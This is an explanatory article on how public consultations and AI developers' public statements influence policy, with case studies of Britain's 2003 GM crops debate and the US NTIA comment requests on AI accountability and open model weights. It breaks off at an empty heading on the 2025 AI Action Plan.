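# How public consultation and developers' public statements shape AI policy

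## How consultation and public statements reach a government

In a public consultation, a government formally invites anyone to comment on a question or proposed policy before it decides. Governments have long consulted on roads, medicines and pollution limits, and in the 2020s several have consulted on whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), which uses to restrict, and how openly companies may release their models. Over the same years, developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have also addressed governments publicly. Their statements include open letters, testimony to legislatures, essays, interviews and positions on particular bills.

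Strictly, a consultation or an open letter influences a government only if it leads to a different decision from the one the government would otherwise have made. A minister who reads every comment and then does exactly what the department had already planned has not been influenced. Outsiders mostly have to rely on traceability, meaning whether they can follow a submitted point to its acceptance, rejection or omission. Traceability does not always indicate influence, because some governments answer every point without changing anything, and some change a law after an unrecorded phone call.

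### The forms of participation

In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (2005), the British researchers Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer listed more than 100 ways of engaging the public and sorted them by the direction in which information flows: from officials to the public (communication), from the public to officials (consultation), or both ways (participation). Six forms matter most for AI policy, and they differ mainly in who takes part.

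In a written request for comment, an agency publishes questions or a draft, sets a closing date and accepts submissions from anyone. The American version goes back to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) recount in *Lost in Translation* that the Act obliges agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments before the final rules take effect. Agencies seek comments on policies that are not binding rules in much the same way, but they generally owe the commenters no reply. Respondents are self-selected. Aaronson and Moreno, who compared consultations in three countries, describe them as mostly policy insiders who already know how to press a case in the capital. Officials can learn a good deal from them, including facts the officials lacked, errors in their drafting and the demands of organised interests, but they cannot learn what the population thinks. Counting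 the comments does not help, because a single campaign can send in thousands of copies of one letter, and language models make that easier. The OECD warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* that malicious actors could skew the outcome by generating misleading contributions in bulk.

A discussion paper draws roughly the same respondents at an earlier stage. The government sets out a problem and some options and invites replies, as Australia's often does. Since the department has not yet settled on a rule, a good reply may still affect which option it picks. But the questions are broad, so the answers are hard to compare, and nobody outside the department knows how seriously it takes each option.

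A survey reaches people who would never write to a ministry. With a representative sample, officials learn how opinion divides across the population, but respondents answer in minutes, often without knowing what the government could offer. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, the American community development specialist Sherry Arnstein (1969) describes how anti-poverty surveys in the 1960s repeatedly "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had assumed that they might get something if they asked for something small. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, she suggests, playgrounds might have ranked lower. Surveys on AI have the same weakness, since a respondent who wants "more regulation" has not chosen a rule or accepted its drawbacks. A survey about AI alone also doesn't measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters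 compared with other issues.

The academic literature is critical of town halls and public hearings. Rowe and Frewer (2000), in *Public Participation Methods*, compared eight forms of participation and rated the hearing relatively low on both its likely acceptability to the public and how well it works as a procedure. Officials tend to hold hearings in government buildings during working hours, which keeps out people on low incomes, and to present narrow choices at a late stage. Speakers testify one after another, with little debate. A hearing usefully shows officials how angry the attendees are, but attendees are rarely typical of the town.

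In a public dialogue, members of the public talk with specialists and officials in one or more meetings, and the organisers report the themes that came up. Organisers who recruit the participants hear from people without a stake, while meetings open to anyone draw people who already care about the issue. Officials hear people's reasons, and sometimes questions that no expert had thought of, but seldom a verdict they could put into law.

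Organisers of a mini-public choose a small group by lot or quota to resemble the population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and reports. Rowe and Frewer describe two classic versions: the consensus conference, in which ten to sixteen lay people question expert witnesses over three days, and the citizens' jury, in which twelve to twenty people meet for perhaps four to ten days. A government can learn from either what ordinary people conclude when given time and information. However, so few people cannot represent a country very exactly, and a forceful speaker can sway a small group. Rowe and Frewer also found that influence depends heavily on the event's context. Danish consensus conferences had visible effects because the public body that ran them had a link to parliament, which the British conferences lacked.

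Rowe and Frewer acknowledge that these ratings are largely their own opinion. They also leave out the written request for comment, which governments have often used for AI. They advise combining forms, for example by surveying people to find out where they disagree before holding hearings.

### What the government promises, and who decides

The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) is a professional body for people who run public participation exercises. Its spectrum (IAP2, 2022) sorts these exercises into five levels by the public's role, each with a promise to the public.

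| Level | What the government sets out to do | What it promises the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give balanced information about the problem and the options | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Get reactions to its analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report what effect the input had |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout, so that officials understand its concerns | To reflect those concerns in the options themselves, and report what effect the input had |
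| Collaborate | Share every part of the decision, including the choice between options | To seek advice on solutions and build it into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out whatever the public decides |

IAP2 lists public comment, surveys, focus groups and public meetings among its techniques for "consult", the second-lowest of its five levels of public participation, so most of what governments have done on AI belongs there. According to IAP2, an organisation that consults promises to tell people how their input influenced the decision. A ministry that gathers comments and announces a policy without explaining how the comments influenced it therefore falls short of this level, however many comments it gathered.

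IAP2 holds that no level is better than another and that each is legitimate, depending on the goals, the time and money available and how much people care about the decision. The Landscape Partnership objects in its *Spectrum of Public Participation* that such a scheme covers only participation at its best and leaves out what happens when an organisation breaks its promise. Some practitioners are also uneasy about the spectrum. IAP2 Canada reported in *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025) that participants in a review had asked for stronger promises to the public and for the words "consult" and "empower" to be reconsidered.

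Decades earlier, Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor districts, and had come to think that much of it was a sham. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people under the name of participation. She calls the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may speak while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold power only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). Consultation on its own, she writes, "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account".

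Arnstein discusses two cases under the same rung, consultation. In New Haven, officials seeking a Model Cities grant called a meeting, ran it themselves and asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents overcharged by local shops needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the decision in Denver, so an exercise's rung does not determine how much influence it has.

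Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was crude, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. It is also harder to apply to AI, because she was writing about poor residents facing a city hall, whereas those who respond to AI consultations include some of the richest companies in the world. Aaronson and Moreno observe that officials already rely on experts with a direct interest in the rules. Giving more power to whoever responds may therefore give it to the firms that the law would bind. The ladder is still a good reminder to ask who decides, but the spectrum is probably more useful for judging a particular consultation, since it contains a promise that an outsider can check.

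### Why ask the public at all

In a 1990 article, Daniel Fiorino, who worked as a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for public participation. The National Academies adopted them in *Understanding Risk*, and they have since become standard. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, whatever the result. The substantive reason is that the public knows things officials do not, so participation improves decisions. The instrumental reason is that people more readily accept decisions they had a part in, which spares the government later protests and distrust.

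Some writers on risk reject public consultation on technical subjects. They argue that the public misjudges dangers, and that a policy built on those misjudgements will protect people less well. Rowe and Frewer reply that experts also disagree and have gaps in their knowledge, and that value judgements come in at every stage, beginning with the choice of which risks to study. That seems right for AI. Experts can measure how often a hiring program makes mistakes, but deciding how many mistakes an applicant should have to put up with is a value judgement.

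The reasons for consulting the public differ in what would count as success. A ministry that wants better decisions needs a few people who can find the fault in its draft, while one that wants acceptance needs many people to feel that officials heard them, and may be tempted to consult them after it has made up its mind. The substantive and instrumental reasons are claims about effects. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) found little empirical support for the benefits that advocates expect, largely because hardly anyone had measured them. The normative reason does not depend on such measurements, but it gives an official little help in choosing between a survey and a jury.

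Asking people for their views and then disappointing them also does harm. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino described a "participatory dilemma" in which people expect more influence over decisions than institutions allow. He added that participation in national policy mostly runs through interest groups and professionals, so individual citizens seldom answer the invitations addressed to them.

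### Judging an exercise

Rowe and Frewer drew up nine criteria for a good public participation exercise. Five concern whether the public will accept the exercise as fair, and the other four, called process criteria, concern whether it works well as a procedure. The following invented case illustrates them.

A labour ministry wants employers to tell job applicants when software has screened them. On 1 July it puts a draft rule and nine questions online and gives people six weeks to respond. It receives 400 responses: 250 from individuals, 90 from companies and trade associations, and 60 from unions, charities and academics. Of the individuals, 180 send the same letter, copied from a union's website, asking that a human review every rejection. In December the ministry publishes the final rule and a summary of the responses, but not the responses themselves. The final rule gives applicants to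 large companies a right to human review.

The criteria of acceptance:

- **Representativeness** (participants should be a broad sample of the affected population): poor. The affected population is everyone who applies for jobs, and one union mobilised nearly half of those who wrote.
- **Independence** (the people who run the exercise should be unbiased): poor. The ministry wrote the draft, the questions and the summary.
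- **Early involvement** (the public should come in as soon as value judgements arise): poor. The draft takes for granted that employers may screen people by software, and none of the nine questions covers whether they should. Rowe and Frewer's own example is asking residents where to put a hazardous plant without having asked whether anyone needs it.
- **Influence** (the output should have a genuine impact on policy): unclear. The rule changed, but the cause of the change is another matter.
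- **Transparency** (outsiders should see how the decision came about): middling. Without the original submissions nobody can check the summary.

And the criteria of process:

- **Resource accessibility** (participants should have the information, expert help, materials and time they need): poor. A trade association's lawyers can manage with six weeks in summer and no explanation of how the software works. Most applicants cannot.
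- **Task definition** (everyone should know the scope of the exercise): good. The questions are clear.
- **Structured decision making** (there should be a visible method for reaching conclusions): absent. Did 180 identical letters count for more than one careful memorandum? The ministry gives no hint.
- **Cost-effectiveness**: good, probably. A web page is cheap, though Rowe and Frewer admit that this criterion is hard to apply.

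This consultation is weak on most of Rowe and Frewer's nine criteria, but the final rule contains exactly what the largest group of respondents wanted. Influence is only one of the criteria, and Rowe and Frewer don't say how much weight each should have. A poor consultation can therefore coincide with a real change in the law, and ministers may never read the report from a good one.

### Four channels, and Kingdon's three streams

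What the public or a developer communicates can act on a government in four ways.

A public statement can put a subject on a government's agenda. Ministers have time for only a handful of problems, and a striking warning from someone they take seriously can move AI ahead of something else. Open letters work well for this, but formal consultations do not, because a government consults on a subject only after deciding to deal with it.

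Communication can also supply information or draft text. Officials who have never trained a large model need to know what a rule would cost, what it would cover by accident, and how to define what they mean to regulate. Developers know this, as do some academics and campaign groups. A submission with a usable clause saves officials drafting work, which gives it an advantage over one that only expresses a concern. A concern is a stated fear of a harm, with or without a remedy. A proposal is a remedy specific enough to draft, specifying who must do what, by when, and who enforces it.

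Consultation responses and public statements also influence a government by signalling political risk. Thousands of identical letters contain very little information about the merits of a rule, but a minister can infer from them that someone is able to organise thousands of people. A company sends a similar signal when it threatens to withdraw a product or move its offices. How much voters care about a policy matters more here than whether they like it, because voters who dislike it but will never base their vote on it pose little political risk.

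Last, communication can lend a policy legitimacy. A minister who can say that the public was heard, or that the industry itself asked for the law, has an easier time in parliament. This can happen without any change to the policy. Governments can use a consultation or a friendly open letter to make a choice they have already made look more legitimate, which is usually what critics mean by window-dressing.

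Influence is easiest to trace when a submission supplies wording for a policy, because anyone can compare the submission with the draft and final versions. When outside input puts an issue on the government's agenda, the evidence is timing, which suggests influence but doesn't prove it. When a government cites a submission or statement to justify a policy, the evidence is quotations in speeches. Political pressure may leave no evidence, because few ministers will say publicly that they gave way.

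A subject can sit on the agenda for years without producing a law. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known explanation, based on interviews with people in and around the federal government. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, statistics, accidents and complaints lead officials to think that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister, the national mood and the balance of organised interests. A major change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and the politics favour action, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows close quickly, and it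 takes persistent, well-connected people, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, to join the streams while one is open.

A warning from a developer works mostly on the problem stream. If neither the developer nor anyone else has a proposal ready, the policy window may close before an alarmed government has anything to enact. A technical consultation feeds the policy stream, and its results can go unused until a scandal or an election makes them useful. The same comments can therefore fail one year and succeed three years later. A weakness of Kingdon's account is that in hindsight almost any law looks like a meeting of streams, so the account is better for identifying what was missing when a proposal failed than for predicting success.

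### Proving influence

Suppose that in October, after the invented ministry's consultation closes but before the final rule is issued, a newspaper reveals that a supermarket's software had rejected every applicant over 55. The minister promises on television to act, and two months later the rule includes human review, as the 180 letters had asked. This agreement between the letters and the rule doesn't show that the letters caused the change. The newspaper report may have caused it, or officials may have planned to add the right from the start and held it back to offer as a concession.

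A comment's absence from the official summary is equally poor evidence that it had no effect. Suppose a professor wrote that the draft definition of screening software would cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The summary does not mention her, but the final rule has a narrower definition. A reader of the summary would conclude that the ministry had ignored her, and might well be wrong. Officials may also soften a draft before they publish it because they know what the objections will be, and a comparison of published drafts would not show that influence.

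Delay also makes the influence of public engagement harder to trace. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, point out that institutions may respond to an exercise months or years after it ends, by which time other events and pressures have also had an effect. Evaluators therefore often judge the process instead, assuming that a well-run exercise is more likely to have good results. This is reasonable, but it cannot establish whether the exercise had any influence.

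The strongest evidence that a submission influenced a policy is an official record of why a passage changed. Without one, researchers can compare the text before and after consultation, look for wording that appears in only one submission, check whether the submission came before the change, and ask whether the same demand reached the government through another channel.

A reader can compare cases using a four-step scale. The scale applies to one point at a time because a government may adopt one suggestion from a submission but not another.

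1. **Acknowledged.** The government records that someone made the point.
2. **Answered.** It accepts or rejects the point and gives a reason.
3. **Changed the text.** Because of the point, it alters a definition, an exemption, a date or some other wording, while the main decision stands.
4. **Changed the decision.** Because of the point, it adopts, drops, delays or redirects a measure.

If the ministry's summary says only that "some respondents" wanted outside audits, it has acknowledged them. If it rejects a ban on screening software because large employers could not read every application by hand, it has answered the people who asked for one. The professor probably changed the text. The 180 letters possibly changed the decision, but no one can claim more than that because the newspaper story came in between. The same scale applies to public statements, so a minister who quotes an open letter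 in a speech has only acknowledged it.

The steps need not come in order, and the professor skipped the first two. Anyone with the published documents can check whether a government acknowledged or answered a point, but the upper two steps always require a judgement about causes. If a point left no trace, the accurate entry is "no trace", which is a weaker claim than "no influence".

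## Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, called GM Nation?, on whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues were its official but independent evaluators and followed the debate while it ran. In *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006), they describe it as an unprecedented experiment for Britain.

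### Why the government held a debate

GM crops had been politically controversial in Britain for years before the 2003 debate. Shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, scientists had argued publicly over the safety of GM potatoes, and campaigners had attacked fields where the government was testing the crops. Officials were also still dealing with the aftermath of the "mad cow" crisis of the mid-1990s, and in 2000 a House of Lords committee had described a "crisis of trust" in science policy. Rowe and colleagues trace the debate to the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), an advisory body whose members represented different sides of the argument. In 2001 it advised the government to hold a wide public debate before deciding whether to allow commercial growing.

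Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted the advice in 2002. She added a review of the science, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, and a study of costs and benefits by the prime minister's Strategy Unit. The government pledged to consider lay people's views alongside those of its experts, but it did not pledge to follow lay people's views.

An independent steering board ran the debate. Its chairman, Malcolm Grant, also chaired the AEBC, and its members held views from across the spectrum on GM farming. Grant says in Open University's *GM* that the board wanted to get away from conventional consultation, in which a government mostly instructs and half-listens. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that eleven of the advisers helping to set up the debate called its £250,000 budget "derisory" and warned that people might see the exercise as public relations.

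### How the parts fitted together

The organisers began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight for members of the public with no involvement in the GM argument and one for people already active in it. For about three hours, moderators explored how each group made sense of the subject. The organisers wanted ordinary people's concerns to shape the questions, and the thirteen multiple-choice questions on the later feedback form came out of these workshops.

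The public phase ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, with three tiers of meetings open to anyone. Six large events with professional facilitators drew about 1,000 people in total. Local authorities and other big organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and the contractors estimated that voluntary groups held over 600. The organisers put total attendance at about 20,000, but they didn't know about many of the smallest meetings. At one stage, a pressure group's website had the most up-to-date list. The final report could hardly include what people said at meetings the organisers had never heard of.

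Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, on paper or on the debate's website, whether or not they had been to a meeting. The steering board counted 36,557 completed forms, and these became its most important evidence.

Because people chose whether to attend or fill in a form, the board also recruited 77 people for comparison, selected to reflect the make-up of the population, and divided them into ten closed groups. The Open University notes that the recruiters excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the GM controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members researched the subject on their own, using the official materials and whatever else they found, and kept diaries. They completed the feedback form at the start and again at the second meeting.

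### Who filled in the forms

Most people who filled in the forms opposed GM crops. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM food, reprints the board's analysis in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Of the respondents, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

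The respondents resembled the population in some respects. Women made up 54% of respondents and 51% of the population, and 86% of respondents lived in England, compared with 84% of the population. The South West was overrepresented, with 22% of the forms and 8% of the people. But respondents who match a population by sex and region can still hold quite different opinions from it if people with strong opinions are more likely to reply.

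The evaluators could test for this because they had commissioned a survey of the general public that used attitude questions from the board's form. Interviewers visited 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September 2003 (Ipsos MORI, *UEA*). In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) used the case to investigate self-selection bias. The table compares some of the form results with the survey figures in Ipsos MORI's *GM Food*.

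| Share who agreed that | Feedback forms | Survey of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (on the form, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |

The self-selected respondents were only slightly more worried about health than everyone else. They differed far more on the benefits, which most of them denied and about half the public thought possible. In the survey, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The respondents' forms therefore reflected public unease fairly accurately but greatly overstated how many people had made up their minds.

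The survey has its own weakness because many of the people interviewed had probably given the subject little thought. Years later, a witness told the Commons Science and Technology Committee about a participant in Wales who joked that researchers had asked people how worried they were about something they had first heard of five minutes earlier.

The biotechnology industry made a stronger accusation than self-selection. McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald that the industry's trade body said campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that cluster analysis proved it. Grant rejected this. The figure probably comes from the board's own analysis, which had grouped respondents by the similarity of their answers and found 47% "implacably" and 32% "somewhat" opposed to GM. But people can give similar answers because they agree. When the board read a random sample of 200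 written comments, it found three that reproduced the same list of ten questions, and no other sign of organisation. That check would catch copied text, but not a campaign that urged its supporters to answer in their own words. Even without orchestration, a debate open to everyone can attract an unrepresentative group of participants.

The board also concluded that people become more hostile to GM the more they engage with it. The forms cannot establish this, since people who already dislike GM crops may be more likely to attend meetings about them. The closed groups are better evidence because the board questioned the same people before and after they spent two weeks considering GM crops. Their attitudes hardened, although they remained more willing than committed opponents to accept some long-term benefits. But there were only 77 of them and no control group, so I would not generalize from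 this about how information affects opposition.

### What the evaluators found

Nobody had planned to evaluate the debate. The researchers offered to do so in August 2002, and worked without payment because the board had no money for an evaluation. Grant later said that he had seen no sign of government enthusiasm for one. Because the evaluators started late, the first workshop was over before they received the board's list of objectives. Several of the objectives, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure.

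The evaluators judged the debate by three sets of criteria. The first was Rowe and Frewer's list of nine, from which they dropped cost-effectiveness because it was too unclear. They also replaced "structured decision making" with "structured dialogue" because the participants were not there to decide anything. The second set was the board's objectives. The third came from asking participants what had been good and bad about the events. Many participants cared about whether they had learned anything, which was not a criterion in either of the other sets.

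An evaluator sat in on all six large meetings, eight of the nine workshops, several of the mid-sized meetings and two of the ten closed groups. The evaluation team also handed out questionnaires, interviewed board members and followed the press. To remain independent, they kept quiet about flaws they noticed during the process.

According to Rowe and colleagues, participants mostly enjoyed the workshops and large meetings and thought the organisers fair and competent. But the participants knew they were not representative, and many complained that the large meetings had consisted mainly of opponents of GM crops, which left nobody to argue with. The board also had only ten weeks after the debate ended to deliver its report, and the evaluators called the analysis in it over-hasty and "methodologically worrying". According to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), a Commons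 committee also criticised the funding and the deadline, and called the exercise "an opportunity missed".

The evaluators rated the debate's influence on policy as minor. Many participants had expected as much.

### The decision of March 2004

Beckett announced the government's policy on 9 March 2004, in a statement printed in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. Britain would oppose commercial growing anywhere in the European Union of the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, if farmers managed them as in the trials. It would agree in principle to one GM maize, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and the companies holding the EU consent would have to monitor herbicide use on ordinary maize and supply new evidence if they wanted to renew the consent in 2006.

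The farm-scale trials explain this pattern much better than the debate does. All the crops tolerated a weedkiller that farmers could spray over the whole field, and the trials measured how this affected farmland wildlife. Beet and oilseed rape did badly on that measure, while maize did well. The public had not distinguished between the crops, so if general hostility to GM crops had decided the matter, the maize would presumably have been rejected too.

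Critics disputed even the maize result. Farmers sprayed ordinary maize with atrazine, a herbicide so harsh that almost any alternative would look good by comparison, and the EU was about to phase it out. John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, therefore called the comparison invalid. Beckett replied that independent scientists had since examined the problem and upheld the finding. *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize* (Novotny, 2004) describes the trials as the only apparent basis for the approval, although Novotny also thought them invalid. Both sides argued about the field trials, and neither Beckett's case for the maize nor the scientific case against it depended on the 36,557 forms.

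Beckett told MPs that the debate had found general unease and little support for early commercial growing. When Whittingdale asked what the point of it had been, she answered that the AEBC had never intended a referendum, only an exploration of the range of public concerns. This was accurate, but she then summed up public opinion as a wish for caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and said that the government's rules met those criteria. Her summary left out the people who wanted no GM crops at all, who were a majority of those who had sent in forms. Whittingdale overstated the opposition when he claimed that the debate showed 90% of "the public" to be against commercial growing. The debate had not measured opinion across the whole public, and only 54% of the forms expressed outright opposition.

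He also quoted leaked minutes of a cabinet sub-committee. According to the minutes, ministers had settled the policy nearly a month earlier and expected the public to dislike it. The leak suggests that they had treated public opposition mainly as a problem of presentation, but it doesn't prove that they ignored the debate's report, which they had received months before settling the policy.

The government acknowledged the demand for a ban and responded to it, but the demand did not change the decision on maize. The debate may have had some effect on the surrounding measures. Beckett proposed a statutory code to keep GM and other crops apart, compensation funded by the GM sector for farmers who lost money through contamination, and guidance on voluntary GM-free zones. Respondents had worried a great deal about contamination, but so had organic farmers and the AEBC, and Beckett cited the AEBC's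 advice for the code.

Three weeks later, on 31 March, Bayer CropScience (2004), the German company that owned the maize variety, announced that it would stop trying to sell it in Britain. The government had not yet specified its conditions, and the company said that another open-ended delay would make the five-year-old variety unprofitable. eFeedLink (2004) reported that a spokesman also described British demand for feed maize as "very limited". No other company had authorisation to grow GM maize in Britain, and according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, the government now thought it unlikely that anyone would grow GM crops there for the foreseeable future.

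The respondents who wanted no GM crops in British fields got that outcome, for the time being, because of a commercial decision by Bayer. Public hostility may have contributed indirectly, since Bayer was waiting for rules on contamination and liability, among other things, and shops had been wary of GM food for years. But that hostility predated the debate and would have affected Bayer without it.

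### The Danish alternative

Denmark had been using a much smaller design, the consensus conference, since the 1980s. A panel of about a dozen lay people first met to learn the basics and choose its own questions. It then put these to experts in public and withdrew to write a report with recommendations, which went to parliament.

The British workshops resembled the first stage of this, since lay people's concerns shaped the questions, but other people then answered those questions by ticking boxes. The 77 people in the closed groups came closer to a Danish panel, because they had time to read and reflect and were not volunteers from one side of the argument. But their task was to serve as a check on the open meetings, and they produced diaries and questionnaires instead of the recommendations a Danish panel would have produced.

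A consensus conference largely avoids self-selection because the organisers choose the panel and can balance it, although people can still decline to take part. The result also depends heavily on which introductory material and experts the organisers choose, and the pressure to agree on a text may hide real disagreement. Only the panel takes part, whereas anyone interested could attend the British meetings, and over two-thirds of those who sent in forms had never been to a meeting on GM before the debate. This openness matters to a government that wants people to feel they had their chance to speak, but it also raises expectations among thousands of people instead of a dozen.

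The Danish report's influence is easier to trace because it contains specific recommendations, with reasons, and a reader can check which ones parliament took up. Britain's finding of "general unease" includes no recommendations to check, and a minister can claim that almost any cautious policy responds to it.

A consultation's influence also depends on who receives its results. Beckett was working within EU rules that required an assessment of each crop's risks to health and the environment. Of the people who returned forms, 93% thought profit drove GM technology more than the public interest did, but that objection is not relevant to such an assessment, however many people share it. A parliament can at least consider the objection, because it can change national law or decide what research to fund, although its options are also limited where EU law applies.

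## American requests for comment, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 to 2025 the US government repeatedly asked the public for written comments on AI policy. Two of its requests, on the accountability of AI companies and the release of open AI models, came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. A third, on a national AI Action Plan, came from the White House. None of the three concerned a binding rule, so the government did not have to respond to the comments. It published them each time, and outsiders have since counted them and compared them with the documents that followed.

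### AI accountability, 2023

NTIA's first request, in April 2023, was about how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the agency said it was interested in measures that give outsiders reliable evidence that a system is legal, safe and trustworthy, and that it would rely on the comments when drafting a report. The request had 34 questions, according to that report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). People had 60 days to answer them.

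Imbue, an AI company that had also submitted a comment, analysed the responses in *Where are the good policy ideas?*. It counted about 1,450 after removing duplicates and throwaway remarks. Of these, 1,262 came from individuals, 76 from non-profits, 52 from corporations, 31 from industry groups and 27 from academic groups.

Corporations and industry groups mostly wanted to regulate themselves. Twenty corporations used the phrase "risk-based", which usually means that a company's duties should grow with the danger of a particular use. Of the twenty, only Imbue opposed this approach, preferring to make companies liable for the harm their products do. Johnson & Johnson asked for "find-and-fix" rules, which encourage a company to look for faults and repair them, rather than "find-and-fine" rules, which punish it for the faults it finds. Non-profits and academics more often wanted enforceable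 legal standards. Three legal scholars at Washington University in St Louis warned that audits and certificates might create trust that companies had not earned, unless strong consumer and civil rights law backed them. Both groups praised the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

Imbue's *The need for trust* used a language model to sort the individual comments. Staff got the most reliable results by asking it yes-or-no questions about each comment, and they checked its answers against those of colleagues and a larger crowd-sourced group. Three quarters of the individuals called for regulation. They worried most about copyright and their own incomes, and much less about bias, deepfakes or systems that nobody can control. Only 9% described harm to themselves, while two-thirds described harm to some group.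 The share who said they were artists was 21%, compared with 1.6% of the American workforce.

Imbue complained that many corporations proposed remedies without saying which harm those remedies would prevent. Individual commenters tended to describe a harm and leave the remedy to the government.

NTIA recommended more than the corporations wanted, and its position was closer to that of the non-profits. According to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Department Calls for Sweeping Audits of AI Models* (2024), NTIA's March 2024 report made eight recommendations, including guidelines for audits and "nutrition labels" for AI, and urged the government to impose "consequences" on companies that create unacceptable risks or make unfounded claims. The similarity doesn't show that the non-profits persuaded NTIA, because it had built its request for comment around outside checks on AI systems before they wrote.

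The report is fairly easy to trace back to the comments. One chapter, NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), covers the points on which many commenters agreed. NTIA also acknowledged many comments on copyright but said almost nothing about the subject, explaining that other federal inquiries were dealing with it. This did not help the artists, but it places their point on the second step of the four-step scale, "answered". The report's recommendations were not binding, and ten months after it came out, a president with quite different views on regulating AI took office.

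### Open model weights, 2024

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. Once a developer has published them, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NTIA to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful general models. Aaronson studied that consultation in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), and she and Moreno later compared it with consultations in two other countries.

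The comment period ran from 20 February to 27 March 2024. The request had nine main questions with many sub-questions, 52 in all by Aaronson's count, and most people answered only one or two. The data company Databricks was one of the few to answer them all. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, publicised the request in speeches at two Washington think tanks. Aaronson found no sign of round tables or other outreach, though she says there may have been some. NTIA received 326 distinct comments, of which 241 came from individuals (81 of them anonymous), 30 from firms, and most of the rest from research bodies, non-profits and trade associations.

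Most of them favoured open models, though many also listed the risks. OpenAI wrote that the industry had room for both open and closed models, but that keeping its own weights private had let it study and reduce risks it discovered after release. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, wanted rules to depend on how people use a model, whether or not its weights are public.

The wider public may have disagreed with the commenters. Aaronson cites a 2023 poll of 1,128 people, conducted by YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The question included opponents' fear that bad actors would use such models to build biological weapons, and it described open-source models as ones with public code, without mentioning weights. Many respondents had probably never considered the matter.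 Even so, the comments are poor evidence that the public wanted open models, because most commenters had a direct stake, for example as engineers or researchers.

NTIA reported to the White House in July 2024 that models with public weights bring more people into AI research, weaken the hold of a few large developers on the market, and let people use AI without handing their data to another company. Many commenters had argued much the same. But by Aaronson's account, the report barely mentions the comments and doesn't show how they affected its conclusions. When she tried to ask the staff, they agreed to talk on 4 October and then cancelled, which is partly why her title compares the consultation to talking to a brick wall.

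Aaronson's evidence concerns whether the comments' influence can be traced, and on that her criticism seems fair. NTIA had devoted a chapter to areas of agreement among commenters four months earlier, so it knew how to do better. Aaronson and Moreno later concluded that the United States had acknowledged the comments without being responsive to them. But Aaronson's evidence doesn't show that the comments had no influence, and she writes that NTIA reached its view after reviewing them and doing its own research.

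The match between the comments and the conclusion doesn't show that the comments influenced it either. In December 2023, two months before NTIA began accepting comments, Davidson said the review's recommendations would aim to maximize the benefits of open-source AI and minimize its harms. An agency with that aim was likely to find benefits regardless of the comments. The best evidence that NTIA listened is Davidson's speech of 21 March 2024, in which he said it had "already learned" to compare the risks of open models with those that already exist, from closed models or from information anyone can find. That lesson may have come from commenters, but it can't have come from the Engine or Databricks submissions, which are dated 27 March.

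If NTIA had done exactly what its commenters wanted, it might have gone against the larger share of the people polled. Calling a written consultation "responsive" therefore means only that the agency responded to the people who wrote in.

### The AI Action Plan, 2025

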